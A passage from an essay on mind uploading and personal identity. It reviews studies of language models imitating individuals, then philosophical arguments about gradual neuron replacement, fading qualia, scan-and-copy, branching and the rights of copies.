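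A later revision, using Claude Opus 5.5, gives the results below. The survey column covers 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes. In the economic games, people's choices affected how much real money they received.

| Basis of the prediction | Survey answers matched | Personality traits (correlation) | Economic games (average error, 0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|
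| Most common or average answer | 59.3% | – | 0.28 |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Interview and surveys | 72.8% | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| Smaller model, fine-tuned on both | 75.2% | 0.84 | 0.24 |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.95 | 0.21 |

Relative accuracy makes imitation look easier than it is. Giving everyone the most common answer, with no information about the individual, scores 75% of the human baseline on the survey. Adding the interview and surveys raises this to 92%, which closes about two thirds of the remaining gap. They don't help at all in the games. The fine-tuned model does better there, but only by giving nearly everyone the same answer. People's accounts of themselves seem to be a better guide to their opinions than to what they do when money is at stake.

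In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test and got much weaker results. They used "digital twins", language models prompted with a person's answers to more than 500 questions. In 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, 1,784 people and their twins answered the same questions. The researchers scored each answer by how close it was to the person's own, with 1 for a perfect match. The twins averaged 0.748, compared with 0.746 for models given only demographic facts, 0.734 for models given no personal information, and 0.629 for random answers.

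The twins did somewhat better at telling people apart. The correlation between twins' and people's answers averaged 0.20, compared with 0.15 for demographics alone. A twin can improve on this measure without getting closer to its person. If two people rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7, twins that answer 3 and 5 have the order right but are each one point off. The twins' answers were closer to the generic model's than to those of the people they were copying, and the twins tended to answer correctly when those people got factual questions wrong. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better than the GPT-4.1 model used for the main results.

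In Park and colleagues' revision, simulations based on both interviews and surveys no longer have the first of these faults. They agree with the person 73% of the time and with a generic simulation 64% of the time. The newer model may explain part of the difference, but the questions were also easier to answer from the record. The interviews contained direct answers to about one question in ten and evidence for inferring answers to about four in ten. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports a problem like the one Peng and colleagues found. When models infer personality from people's writing, many have a low average error because their estimates stay close to what is typical of the population.

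In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built several models from a volunteer's ten years of private messages. Judges ranked the models' answers and the volunteer's real ones by how likely each was to have come from the volunteer. Five strangers, who had only a short profile to go on, found one model more convincing than the real person. Seven people who had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years ranked the real answers first more often than any model's. The models were small by current standards, with 7 billion parameters. Fine-tuning mainly helped them capture the volunteer's style, while looking up old messages helped with opinions. By automatic measures of similarity, adding older messages helped up to about eight years back, then made the imitation slightly worse, perhaps because the volunteer had changed.

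In *Who are you? The Personal Imitation Game*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) also measured how well people imitate each other. In groups of three who knew one another well, one person, the judge, chatted by text with the other two and had to work out which of them was pretending to be the other. The three spent up to ten minutes planning an imaginary task, such as getting a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper. The judges were right in 17 of 30 rounds, which is no better than guessing, and those who were wrong were 72% confident on average.

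The team then had Gemini 1.5 Pro, by now an old model, impersonate one of the authors, using 434,085 messages he had sent or received, a personality test and a short autobiography. The judges, who were his friends and colleagues, picked the AI over a human impersonator in 7 of 10 rounds, and the author over the AI in 13 of 20. Neither result differs reliably from chance. Since people can barely recognise a friend in this game, a machine that does well at it hasn't come very close to being that friend.

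A short chat also can't show whether a model would keep matching a person over many years. Brunet (2026), in *Identity from the Outside*, argues that over long periods a copy should match the range of things the original might have done, and how likely each was. It shouldn't have to make the same choices, because the original could have chosen differently too. By that standard, the jewel that felt nothing for Cathy could still be a faithful copy if the man himself might easily have felt nothing for her.

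## Replacing the brain a part at a time

Egan's surgeons remove the whole brain in one operation, after a device has spent decades learning to imitate all of it. In gradual replacement, each device has to imitate only one neuron. Chalmers describes a version in which a tiny robot attaches itself to a neuron, learns which cells the neuron is connected to and learns to reproduce its behaviour. When the imitation is good enough, the robot replaces the neuron. The process repeats, one neuron at a time, until none of the originals is left.

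The replacements can be silicon chips that stay in the skull, which leaves an artificial brain in a living body. They can also send signals by radio to a computer elsewhere that does the neurons' work, so that the mind ends up in the computer and could later run without the body.

A chip that replaces one neuron has to convert incoming chemicals and electrical pulses into digital signals, then convert its output back. Once a neighbouring neuron has also been replaced, the two chips can exchange digital signals directly. The artificial part of the brain therefore grows in patches that need chemical signals only at their edges, where they meet living neurons. Nobody can build such chips today, but philosophers have discussed the procedure since at least 1980 because it has no obvious moment at which the person could stop being conscious or become somebody else.

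### Whether experience would fade

Suppose that silicon can't support consciousness. After the whole procedure, a person would have no experiences, even though their new brain had the same functional organization as the old one and they talked and acted as before. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) asks what would happen during the replacement to the person's qualia, the felt qualities of their experience. They would either stop suddenly when one chip went in or fade over many replacements.

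If visual experience stops suddenly during the replacement, a surgeon could turn all of it off and on by swapping one neuron for its chip and back again. If the surgeon replaced that neuron a few molecules at a time, changing just a few molecules would switch the experience on or off. No known basic law of nature works like this. Small causes can have large effects, but there are always intermediate causes with intermediate effects.

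To show what fading would involve, Chalmers imagines a man called Joe, whose brain is half silicon, at a noisy basketball game. Where Joe once saw bright red and yellow uniforms, he now sees pale pink and murky brown. He hears the crowd as a distant rumble, and his throbbing headache has become a twinge. But his chips do everything the neurons they replaced did, so he still exclaims at the bright uniforms and complains about the noise. He also believes what he says, at least if beliefs depend on how a brain functions. Joe is thoughtful and rational but wrong about nearly everything he experiences.

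Experience fades in ordinary life, for instance as people fall asleep, but their abilities fade with it. Some blind patients insist that they can see, but Chalmers thinks they no longer form beliefs normally, whereas Joe reasons as well as anyone. Chalmers finds Joe so implausible that he rejects the assumption that led to Joe, and concludes that the person's experiences probably stay vivid throughout the replacement and afterwards.

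A silicon brain might still have different experiences, such as seeing blue where the old brain saw red. Chalmers answers with a second thought experiment. If so, the gradual replacement must include two stages that differ by no more than a tenth of the brain but produce noticeably different experiences. A surgeon installs chips for that tenth beside the neurons they copy, with a switch between the two. If the material made a difference, an apple would change colour in the patient's experience each time someone flipped the switch, but the patient would stare straight at it without noticing. This seems even harder to believe than Joe's case, so Chalmers infers that functional isomorphs not only have experiences but have the same ones.

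Chalmers offers both arguments as reasons to find one view more plausible, not as proofs. Performing the operation wouldn't prove that view either, because a functional isomorph would report the same experiences whether or not it had any. He predicts that once people have friends and relatives with partly artificial brains who behave normally, few will seriously doubt their consciousness. He may be right, but Egan's Daphne would also have convinced her friends by behaving normally.

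### The reply that consciousness needs biology

Biological theorists of consciousness hold that only living things, or only things made of the right biological material, can be conscious. Someone can accept this view without accepting the biological view of identity, and vice versa. A biological theorist of consciousness has to say what it would be like to be Joe.

The philosopher John Searle gave a frightening answer, which Chalmers quotes. Doctors hold up a red object and ask a half-replaced patient what they see. The patient wants to cry out "I'm going totally blind", but hears their own voice calmly reporting a red object. Egan's jewel was also unable to control a body it could feel, but it had separate circuits in which to panic. Searle's patient has only neurons doing exactly what they would do in a calm patient, and chips that, on this view, don't think. Chalmers therefore objects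 that there is nowhere in the patient's head for the panic to be. Such a patient is possible only if beliefs can be independent of everything that happens in a brain.

In *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, Searle (1990) allowed that silicon chips or even vacuum tubes might be able to think, but he denied that a machine thinks just because it runs the right program. He therefore needed to claim only that copying the neurons' signals doesn't guarantee that a patient will keep their sight, not that every patient would go blind.

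Another option is to accept that Joe could exist. The neuroscientist Anil Seth reports in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025) that the philosopher Ned Block thinks the replacement argument begs the question. If consciousness depends on the brain's material, replacing that material would change Joe's experience, and he might not notice, since people can miss changes in what they experience. Chalmers calls Joe healthy because his brain functions normally. *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (Mogensen, 2025) gives Block's reply that Joe's introspection is failing completely, and that defining health by function alone assumes what Chalmers needs to prove. Block's objection is fair, but accepting it means that a patient partway through the procedure could no longer rely on their own sense that nothing had changed.

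Seth, in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, argues that Joe could not exist, because no silicon chip could match a neuron perfectly. Some neurons seem to fire to clear their own metabolic waste, so a chip that fired at the same times would need a metabolism too. His paper also gives the philosopher Rosa Cao's example of nitric oxide, which carries signals in the brain and passes through cell membranes, so chips would have to detect it in an unmanageable number of places. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith also points to electromagnetic fields and the fine timing of signals. If the chips get these things wrong, a half-replaced person will behave differently, and might well tell the surgeon that the colours were going grey. Experience and behaviour would then fade together, as they do when someone falls asleep.

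In his essay, Seth writes that the replacement argument "fails at its first hurdle". His paper, *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, makes the weaker claim that these points challenge the assumption that silicon could do the job but don't disprove it. The evidence fits the weaker claim better. Neurons that fire to clear waste show that a chip would have to reproduce more than an engineer might expect, perhaps by calculating how much waste would have built up, but they don't show that no device could do it. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers argues that an upload only has to match a brain to within the brain's ordinary background noise. Differences that small wouldn't make Joe start complaining about grey uniforms, so a slightly imperfect Joe raises the same difficulty as a perfect one.

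Seth has a positive reason for thinking that life matters to consciousness. He argues that perception consists of the brain's best guesses about what is causing its sensory signals, and that the brain's primary function is to keep the body alive by predicting and controlling things such as heart rate. Emotions and moods are guesses about how well this is going. Staying alive involves the chemistry of every cell, whereas silicon chips don't have to keep themselves alive. Seth admits that he has no decisive argument and that his is a minority view. In a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers, cited in the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's book draft *AI and Consciousness*, 70% expected machines to become conscious by 2100.

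If a silicon neuron is impossible, gradual replacement can't be carried out, and there is no need to settle what a perfect replacement would feel like. Other biological theorists make a stronger claim, that a machine could do everything a frog does and still not be conscious, because it is made of silicon rather than carbon. In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, Schwitzgebel says this can't be entirely ruled out. One challenge to this claim is that intelligent aliens have plausibly evolved in many different materials, which makes it harder to believe that only ours can support consciousness.

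Mogensen shows how someone who makes the stronger claim could describe Joe without giving him false beliefs about dull colours. Suppose that admirers of Aristotle replace the bronze in a statue of him with gold, a tiny piece at a time. Partway through, there is no fact about whether a bronze statue of Aristotle stands on the pedestal, but there is certainly no bronze statue of anyone else there. Now suppose that an experience is a certain pattern of activity in a brain. Halfway through the replacement, there is no fact about whether the object in Joe's head still counts as a brain. So there is also no fact about whether he is having his original, vivid experience, but he certainly isn't having a paler one.

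This answer requires consciousness to have borderline cases, which many philosophers find impossible to imagine. Mogensen points out that humans evolved from single cells by small steps, so a sharp line between conscious and unconscious ancestors would also be hard to believe in. He also has to explain what happens if a surgeon replaces all the neurons for vision first. If seeing and hearing were conscious independently, Joe would go blind, keep his hearing and not notice. Mogensen's answer works only if sights and sounds are conscious purely as parts of one whole experience, so that Joe either has the whole experience, has none of it, or is a borderline case. Neuroscientists disagree about whether consciousness involves activity across the whole brain in this way. If it does, and if consciousness needs neurons, someone who stopped the procedure halfway could live for decades with no fact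 about whether they were conscious.

### Dave's hundred months

Even if the experiences continue, they might belong to somebody else. To address this, Chalmers imagines that surgeons replace 1% of a man's brain each month for 100 months. The man is called Dave before the procedure, Dave-1 after one month and Dave-100 at the end, when his brain is wholly artificial. The argument has two premises:

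1. Dave is the same person as Dave-1, Dave-1 is the same person as Dave-2, and so on for every month.
2. If that is so, Dave is the same person as Dave-100.

It follows that Dave is Dave-100. The second premise only applies the transitivity of identity, which caused trouble for Locke, a hundred times. Someone who rejects the first premise has to say that in one particular month, replacing 1% of a brain ended one person and began another. The surgeons could also replace as little as one neuron at a time, and then replacing a single neuron would have to be able to kill someone. Since neurons die every day, people might then be dying without knowing it.

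An objector can reply that survival, unlike numerical identity, comes in degrees. On this view, Dave survives almost completely as Dave-1, less as Dave-50 and perhaps not at all as Dave-100, so the procedure kills him slowly. Chalmers asks why anyone should believe this when Dave could simply be living on. Unlike Reid's forgetful general, Dave-100 remembers everything Dave would have remembered with his old neurons, so the replacement hasn't reduced psychological connectedness. Dave has lost only his original material. Ordinary brains also replace their material over the years, so the objection would imply that everyone is slowly dying in the same way.

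Chalmers's other argument concerns a procedure that takes only hours, during which Dave stays awake. It has four steps:

1. Replacing one neuron, or a small group, doesn't interrupt Dave's consciousness from one moment to the next.
2. If nothing interrupts it from moment to moment, it continues through the whole procedure.
3. If it continues through the whole procedure, there is a single stream of consciousness from beginning to end.
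4. If there is a single stream, the original person survives.

Someone who holds a biological theory of consciousness will reject the first step. An animalist could accept the first three and reject the fourth, at least if the stream of consciousness ends up in a distant computer and the body dies. Chalmers has since admitted that the fourth step isn't beyond doubt, because he can perhaps conceive of a stream that starts with one subject and finishes with another.

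An unbroken stream of consciousness can't be necessary for survival, since people survive dreamless sleep and general anaesthetics. Wiley, in *The Stream of Consciousness and Personal Identity*, argues against making the stream the test of identity, using medical cases in which it should break. On the philosopher Barry Dainton's version of the test, as Chalmers explains it, a sleeper survives the night if the stream would have run on unbroken had they been conscious throughout. Dainton concludes that people can survive gradual replacement but not a sudden upload. Chalmers's own argument needs only the claim that an unbroken stream is enough for survival. Wiley's cases don't count against that claim, but they make it harder to argue that a procedure kills someone merely because it interrupts the stream.

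If Dave survives a procedure that takes hours, it is hard to see why he wouldn't survive one that takes minutes, then seconds, and eventually one that replaces his whole brain at once. Chalmers suggests that anyone who accepts slow replacement but rejects instant replacement should say that identity passes from stage to stage, which makes the intermediate stages essential. Many people think this way about the ship of Theseus. If its planks are replaced over years, or even days, it remains the same ship, but a duplicate built from scratch is a new one. Chalmers hesitates to rely on the comparison because people may only be choosing how to use the word "same" for the ship, whereas whether Dave survives seems to be a deeper question.

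### Whether speed matters

*The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy* (Wiley and Koene, 2016) argues that the intermediate stages of gradual replacement make no difference. It compares three procedures that all produce the same artificial brain, down to the last atom. In scan-and-copy, technicians freeze, slice and scan the brain, then build the artificial one from the record. In instant replacement, billions of artificial neurons settle beside the real ones, learn their behaviour and all take over when someone flips a switch. In gradual replacement, they take over a few at a time.

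Scan-and-copy and instant replacement seem to differ mainly in distance, because a scan lets technicians build the new brain across the room or on another planet. But an artificial neuron can't occupy exactly the same place as the real one either. It sits perhaps 10 to 100 thousandths of a millimetre away, and over a whole brain these displacements add up to hundreds or thousands of kilometres. If distance mattered, either there would be a sharp cut-off, so that a person survived a jump of one length but died if it was slightly longer, or survival would decrease gradually with distance. In the second case, of two identical brains, the one further away would contain less of the original person and more of somebody new. Wiley and Koene find both ideas absurd. They also suspect human bias, because the distances that seem safe happen to be the ones too small for people to notice.

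Wiley and Koene then make the same argument about speed. Replacing a brain takes about 1,000 days at 1,000 neurons a second, 100 days at 10,000 a second, and one day at a million a second. (Dave's 1% a month is roughly 330 a second.) Anyone who thinks that people survive slow replacement but not fast replacement needs either a cut-off speed or a gradual change between the two. No examination of the finished brain could reveal how fast the surgeons had worked, so Wiley and Koene prefer the simpler theory that speed doesn't affect identity.

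Arguments of this kind can seem to prove too much, since the same reasoning in small steps would show that a heap of sand is no different from a single grain. Wiley and Koene answer that everyone agrees from the start that a heap differs from a grain, whereas the dispute here is whether the two ends of the series differ at all. Their opponents therefore need an independent reason to think they do.

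Wiley and Koene believe that people survive all three procedures, much as a novel survives in a new copy. But their argument shows at most that people survive either all three or none, and the philosophers Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider think people survive none. They object that an uploaded person would have to get from brain to computer without passing through the space between, which objects don't do. They think gradual uploading has the same problem, because there must be a "dramatic moment" when the computer assembles the data and the new mind begins.

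Chalmers replies that gradual replacement, as he understands it, has no dramatic moment of the kind Corabi and Schneider describe. Each artificial neuron works as part of the brain from the time it goes in, and if the person moves, they move one neuron at a time. He adds that some objects do move without passing through the places in between, as Yale University did in the early eighteenth century if its move to New Haven took effect by decree. This is weak support, because people can settle a university's location by agreement but not a person's. His first reply is stronger, but it doesn't cover every procedure that looks gradual. If implants record a brain for ten years and a computer then starts a mind from the recording, only the recording was gradual, and the dramatic moment comes when someone turns the computer on.

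Corabi and Schneider also argue that if gradual uploading preserved a stream of consciousness, it could preserve the same stream in two places. Chalmers answers that a second set of chips would either be an idle spare or help run the brain, in which case it would belong to the same system as the first. If the two sets later separated, the result would be fission, which is just as puzzling for an ordinary brain.

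### Old parts and new parts

In *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, Clas Weber (2025) offers the independent reason that Wiley and Koene ask for. He thinks a person can survive gradual replacement but not instant replacement or scan-and-copy. His argument starts with cars and trees. An owner keeps the same car if a garage fits a few new parts at each service, but gets a new car if the garage throws everything away overnight and assembles the same model from new parts. If speed never mattered, as Wiley and Koene claim, the outcome would be the same in both cases.

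According to Weber, the speed of replacement matters because it affects immanent causation, in which a thing's earlier states cause its later ones. For example, a ball is round today because it was round yesterday. If one of Michelangelo's statues crumbled to dust and somebody put all the dust back in its old arrangement, the result would be a replica, because the statue's earlier state did too little to bring about the new one.

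When someone replaces a part, the new part at first contributes nothing to this kind of continuity. After it has worked in the object for a while, it becomes one of the old parts. Weber measures the level of immanent causation by the share of old parts among all the parts that bring about the object's next state. His model is an object with 100 parts, in which a new part takes three units of time to become an old one:

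- At one replacement per unit, ten new parts have gone in after ten units. Seven have become old and three are still new, so the old parts' share is 97%.
- At five per unit, 50 have gone in and 15 are still new, so the share is 85%.
- At ten per unit, all 100 have gone in and 30 are still new, so the share is 70%.
- If all 100 go in at once, every part is new and the share is zero.

In the third case, none of the original parts is left, but most of the parts count as old. Dave-100 could likewise have the same brain Dave started with, although it is now silicon. Instant replacement and scan-and-copy, by contrast, destroy one brain and supply another. Weber adds the premise that a person survives only if their mental hardware continues to exist and work. Taken strictly, this premise shows only that the sudden procedures kill the person. To show that Dave survives, Weber also needs the claim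 that continuing hardware is enough, a claim he takes from views that tie a person's survival to a brain that can support their mental life.

All the procedures produce identical brains, but this doesn't refute Weber, because a brain can be an exact match and still have the wrong history, as Chalmers's twin does. The more serious disagreement is about Weber's premise. A narrow psychological theorist can accept it, and should then reconsider Ngo's protagonist. If his brain has grown over ten years to include hundreds of processors, it may outlast its original tissue, and the man may survive the hospital. A wide psychological theorist will reject the premise, since on that view any reliable cause of psychological continuity is enough. An animalist can agree with Weber for a different reason. Animalists usually hold that an organism can survive the loss of its brain, so replacing the brain with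 chips leaves the animal alive, while scan-and-copy destroys it.

Wiley and Koene's dilemma about cut-offs still applies. In Weber's model, the share of old parts falls smoothly as replacement speeds up. The share of new parts levels off at the time a new part needs to settle in and become an old part, divided by the time the whole procedure takes. The same calculation works for a brain, but nobody knows how long an artificial neuron would need to settle in. The table gives the lowest share that old parts would reach under three guesses about that time.

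| Neurons replaced per second | Length of procedure | Settles in an hour | Settles in a day | Settles in ten days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 days | 99.996% | 99.9% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 100 days | 99.96% | 99% | 90% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 day | 96% | 0% | 0% |
| All at once | None | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If the first guess is right, a one-day procedure is about as safe as the slowest case in Weber's model, but if either of the other two is right, it is as bad as instant replacement. The patient would feel the same afterwards in every case, so surgeons couldn't find out which guess is right by asking the patient.

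Even someone who knew the right column would have to say how low the share can go before the person dies. Weber accepts that there is either a sharp cut-off, which may be impossible to discover, or a range of cases in which survival is indeterminate. But he replies that the same choice arises for cars and trees, and that anyone who thinks people are different has to explain why. He thinks the threshold is most plausibly blurred, with borderline cases below it and complete survival above it, so a patient at 97% isn't 3% dead.

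Many people feel that their own survival can't be a borderline matter, because either they will wake up or they won't. Weber thinks they feel this because they imagine their future from the inside. Nobody can imagine having a borderline experience, but that doesn't rule out borderline cases of survival. Believers in a further fact will disagree, but everyone else who follows Weber has to accept that at some speeds of replacement, a surgeon who knew every physical detail still couldn't tell the patient whether they would live.

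Weber would choose the gradual procedure over the others, and Chalmers calls it the safest form of uploading. A slow operation may save the patient's life if Weber is right, and only takes more time if Wiley and Koene are right.

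## Scanning, copying and branching

Weber's preference for the gradual procedure is useful only to a patient who can choose it. According to Chalmers, many people expect destructive scan-and-copy to become possible first. Technicians would freeze and slice the brain, destroying it, and load a record of its neurons and their connections into a program that simulates how neurons behave. If this worked, the result would be a brain emulation, a computer model that reproduces how that particular brain works closely enough to behave as it would.

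Nondestructive scan-and-copy leaves the brain working. It would need something like today's functional magnetic resonance imaging, which works from outside the skull, but precise enough to record activity in single neurons and the junctions between them. Chalmers wrote in 2014 that no such scanner was on the horizon. The tiny robots he describes for gradually replacing neurons might work instead, if they learned how each neuron behaves without replacing it.

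A nondestructive scan leaves two candidates for being the original person, a situation philosophers call branching. A destructive scan can also lead to branching, since technicians could run the same record on two computers.

### BioDave and DigiDave

Chalmers imagines that technicians uploaded Dave yesterday and left his brain and body unharmed. He calls the man with the old brain BioDave and the upload DigiDave, and supposes that both are conscious. BioDave will naturally think that he is Dave and that DigiDave is a copy. He will also expect to keep Dave's possessions and friends. Chalmers builds an argument on this reaction:

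1. In nondestructive uploading, DigiDave isn't Dave.
2. If DigiDave isn't Dave in nondestructive uploading, he isn't Dave in destructive uploading either.
3. Therefore, in destructive uploading, DigiDave isn't Dave.

If the argument works, destructive uploading kills Dave and leaves a digital twin. The second premise is plausible because the upload could be exactly the same in both cases, with the only difference being what happened to a brain somewhere else.

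Parfit's *Why Our Identity Is Not What Matters* supports the first premise with the case of a traveller to Mars. He has used the teletransporter many times when he tries a new scanner that doesn't destroy his body but damages his heart, leaving him only a few days to live. His replica on Mars promises him by video link to look after his wife and children and finish his book, but he finds this only slightly consoling. When the traveller pinches himself, the replica feels nothing, so it seems clear that they are two people, one of whom is about to die.

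A writer at the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) finds Chalmers's argument convincing and reports that the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci takes a similar view. Someone who thinks Dave could survive destructive uploading has three main replies.

**The closest continuer.** A closest-continuer theorist rejects the second premise, because DigiDave is Dave's closest continuer only if BioDave is gone. The usual objection is that survival then depends on what happens to somebody else. Parfit shows how odd this can be by supposing that scientists on Io, a moon of Jupiter, have received the same signal as those on Mars. If they ignore it, the traveller lives on as the replica on Mars. If they build a second replica, he stops existing when it wakes up, and a new person takes over his body on Mars without anyone there noticing. Parfit uses this case against psychological theories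 that forbid branching, but it also applies to a closest-continuer theory on which nobody survives a tie.

The problem could arise for people who have their brains frozen at death. Chalmers points out that technicians might make an upload from a frozen brain and later revive the brain. A closest-continuer theorist might have to say that the upload was the dead person for a century and stopped being that person when the brain was revived.

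**Identity with both.** Another reply rejects the first premise and says that DigiDave and BioDave are both Dave. But identity is transitive, so BioDave would then be DigiDave, although the two have different bodies and, by now, different thoughts. One could insist that they are one person with two bodies and a divided mind. Parfit grants that this makes sense but thinks it distorts the idea of a person too much. If the two met as strangers many years later and played tennis, we would have to say that one person was playing against himself.

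**Fission.** The remaining reply is that Dave isn't identical with either successor but keeps what matters in survival. Parfit supports it with a case in which surgeons transplant each half of his own brain into a different body. People have survived with only half a brain, so he would survive if one transplant worked and the other half were destroyed. If both work, he has the same relation to each person who wakes up as he would have had to a sole survivor, so Parfit argues that the second success can't make the outcome a failure.

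Speaks (2018), in *Personal identity and division*, turns this into a choice between operations. Suppose each transplant has a 0.6 chance of success, so a patient who has one transplant has a 0.6 chance of survival. With two, the chance that exactly one works is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48, and the chance that at least one works is 0.84. A patient who cares about identity and thinks a double success would end their existence should therefore ask for only one transplant. But almost anyone would ask for both, which suggests people care more about having at least one successor than about having exactly one.

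The fission reply implies that BioDave isn't Dave, even though all he did was sit through a painless scan. The IEET article calls this "quite a stretch", because BioDave is just Dave with a new name. In Parfit's case, the two halves of the brain have equal claims to be the original person, whereas BioDave has the whole original brain and DigiDave has none of it. A defender of the narrow psychological theory will therefore say that only BioDave has the right kind of link to Dave. BioDave and DigiDave have equal claims only if the cause of psychological continuity doesn't matter, as Parfit believed. Chalmers thinks fission is the optimist's best reply, but he would still hesitate before undergoing destructive uploading.

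### Lewis's two people and branching identity

The philosopher David Lewis hoped to show that nobody has to choose between identity and relation R. He thought of a person as made up of short-lived stages, just as a road is made up of stretches. Two roads can share a stretch before they fork, and on Lewis's view two people can share their early stages. BioDave and DigiDave therefore both existed before the scan and both survived it. We can still speak of one Dave before the scan because, for everyday purposes, we count people as one if they have shared all their stages so far.

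In *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters*, Parfit objects that this saves the wrong person. Suppose that BioDave dies soon after the scan and DigiDave lives for decades. Relation R links the stage they shared before the scan to DigiDave's later life. Before the scan, then, BioDave had what matters if that is R, but not if it is identity, because the long life ahead belonged to someone else.

Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"*, answers that the two men share every thought before the scan. A single shared wish can't be selfish about one man's survival and kind about the other's, so neither man can want survival for himself alone. They can want either that at least one of them survives, which Lewis calls the weak desire, or that both do, which he calls the strong desire. DigiDave clearly gets what matters even though the strong desire is not satisfied. The desire that counts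 must then be the weak one, which BioDave had too.

Lewis tests this on an insurance policy from Justin Leiber's novel *Beyond Rejection*. A company records a customer's mind from time to time, and after a fatal accident it plays the latest recording into the blank brain of a new body. Lewis says that anyone who would be satisfied with this policy mainly has the weak desire. Many people wouldn't be satisfied, and his argument gives them little reason to change their minds unless they already believe that two people can share a thought.

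Lewis's account also makes the number of people in a room depend on what happens later. Parfit compares it to saying that East and West Germany were already different nations before 1945. If technicians ran Dave's record a thousand times, a thousand and one people would have shared his first day at school. Baber (2024) avoids this by identifying people with stages instead of whole lives. On this view, one person exists before fission and two exist afterwards, each of whom was that person, but the question of how many people there were all along has no answer.

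Michael Cerullo drops the rule that identity can't branch. On his view, called branching identity, a person's consciousness continues in every being that has at least half of their psychological structure, so Dave's continues in both BioDave and DigiDave. Cerullo bases this threshold on medical cases. Patients can survive losing one half of the brain, and when surgeons cut the fibres between the halves to treat severe epilepsy, each half seems to have its own stream of consciousness, which continues the patient's earlier one.

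Cerullo also imagines a device that switches control between a brain and its artificial duplicate every 30 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to notice. If only the brain carried the person, a new person would appear within a single moment of experience, while the patient behaved normally. This weakens the claim that the artificial parts can never carry the person. But the brain and the duplicate alternate in running one mind, whereas BioDave and DigiDave run separately.

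Cerullo's view usefully gives a definite answer in cases that its rivals can't settle. For example, DigiDave's status doesn't depend on whether BioDave is alive. But BioDave and DigiDave can't both be numerically identical with Dave, so "identity" here has to mean something looser. The view then comes close to Parfit's, with the added claim that consciousness continues along both branches. Dave may still want to know which experiences to expect tomorrow, and the answer "both" is hard to understand when nobody will have both sets.

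### Sending information or sending a person

Goldwater (2021), in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, argues that scan-and-copy works like a fax, which reproduces the marks from one sheet of paper on a new sheet elsewhere while the original stays where it was. If a person is a brain, an animal or any other particular object, that person stays behind like the original sheet. A person could be uploaded only if they were themselves a piece of information, an abstract thing that can exist in many places at once.

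Goldwater illustrates the difference with novels and paintings. Every copy of a novel is genuine, and the novel survives the loss of its first copy if others exist, but a painting doesn't survive as a photograph. On most theories of personal identity, including psychological ones, people are more like paintings, because at most one of two duplicates can be the real person. Goldwater concludes that these theories rule out survival by upload.

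He thinks that psychological theorists miss this because "transferring" a memory can mean two things. A brain transplant moves memories along with the brain that stores them, as the post moves a letter, while a scan transfers only their contents, as a fax does. So readers who feel that a person goes wherever their transplanted brain goes need not accept that a scan would move anyone.

A wide psychological theorist can accept all this and reply that nothing needs to travel, because a scan can be a reliable cause of the later person's memories. Goldwater must also claim that a particular thing can't continue to exist across a gap if only information crosses it. Biological and narrow psychological theorists already believe something like this, but wide theorists deny it.

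Goldwater also criticises the use of sped-up gradual replacement to show that Dave could survive an instant upload. Replacing the fibres in a sheet of paper doesn't send a fax, however quickly it's done, because nothing leaves the sheet. This objection is strongest when the new chips stay in the skull. If robots pass each neuron's work by radio to a distant computer, the whole mind ends up elsewhere, although nobody has sent a complete record of it. Goldwater's distinction between repairing a thing and transmitting its contents doesn't clearly settle that case.

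Some supporters of uploading think of people as patterns of information. According to The New Atlantis, Patrick Hopkins, a philosopher and transhumanist, objects that they claim to be materialists but treat the mind as a dualist would, as something separable from the body. Walker (2011) makes a more modest case for uploading, using the distinction between a type, such as a novel, and its tokens, the individual copies. He accepts that uploading loses the token but says it saves the type, and he thinks this may be worth the loss.

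The blog post *Downloading Hauskeller* gives the philosopher Michael Hauskeller's reply to the comparison with books. James Joyce's *Ulysses* is the same novel on paper and on a screen, but people may be more like readers than like novels. Two readers whose minds were full of the same page at the same moment would still be two people. BioDave and DigiDave also start to contain different information as soon as they have different experiences, whereas a novel stays the same. Anyone who says that Dave is a pattern has to explain how much the pattern can change before it becomes a different one.

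### Many copies and their rights

Technicians who can run a record once can run it many times. *Transparent Minds in Science Fiction* (Matthews, 2023) discusses two stories about copied minds. In Dennis Taylor's novel *We Are Legion (We Are Bob)*, an uploaded man who controls a space probe builds more probes, loads backups of himself into them and wonders whether they will be him. In Rachel Swirsky's "Grand Jeté", a father uses scans of his dying daughter Mara to make an artificial replacement, Ruth. Ruth remembers being Mara, but she has experiences that Mara doesn't share and comes to prefer tragic ballets to comic ones.

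Parfit thought that dividing into two people could be slightly worse or slightly better than ordinary survival. Both successors might want to write the same book, though only one of them needs to, and the woman they both loved couldn't give each of them her undivided attention. But a man who longed to be both a novelist and a philosopher could have both careers. Sharing out chores would be harder. If Dave plans to go to the beach while his copy does his taxes, the copy will also wake up wanting to go to the beach, and will ask why he should be the one to do the taxes.

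BioDave and DigiDave will also both want Dave's house. Chalmers says it is natural to give DigiDave some rights, but not the rights BioDave has to Dave's possessions and friends. This is easy to defend if only BioDave is Dave, but much harder if Dave survives equally as both.

In Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*, customers agree that an artificial copy will take over their legal identity while the originals retire to the Moon. After doctors cure the illness that led one man to sign up, the original wants his old life back. His claim to be the original is strong, but he and the copy both remember signing the contract. A court could enforce their agreement about the property without deciding which of them is the man who signed.

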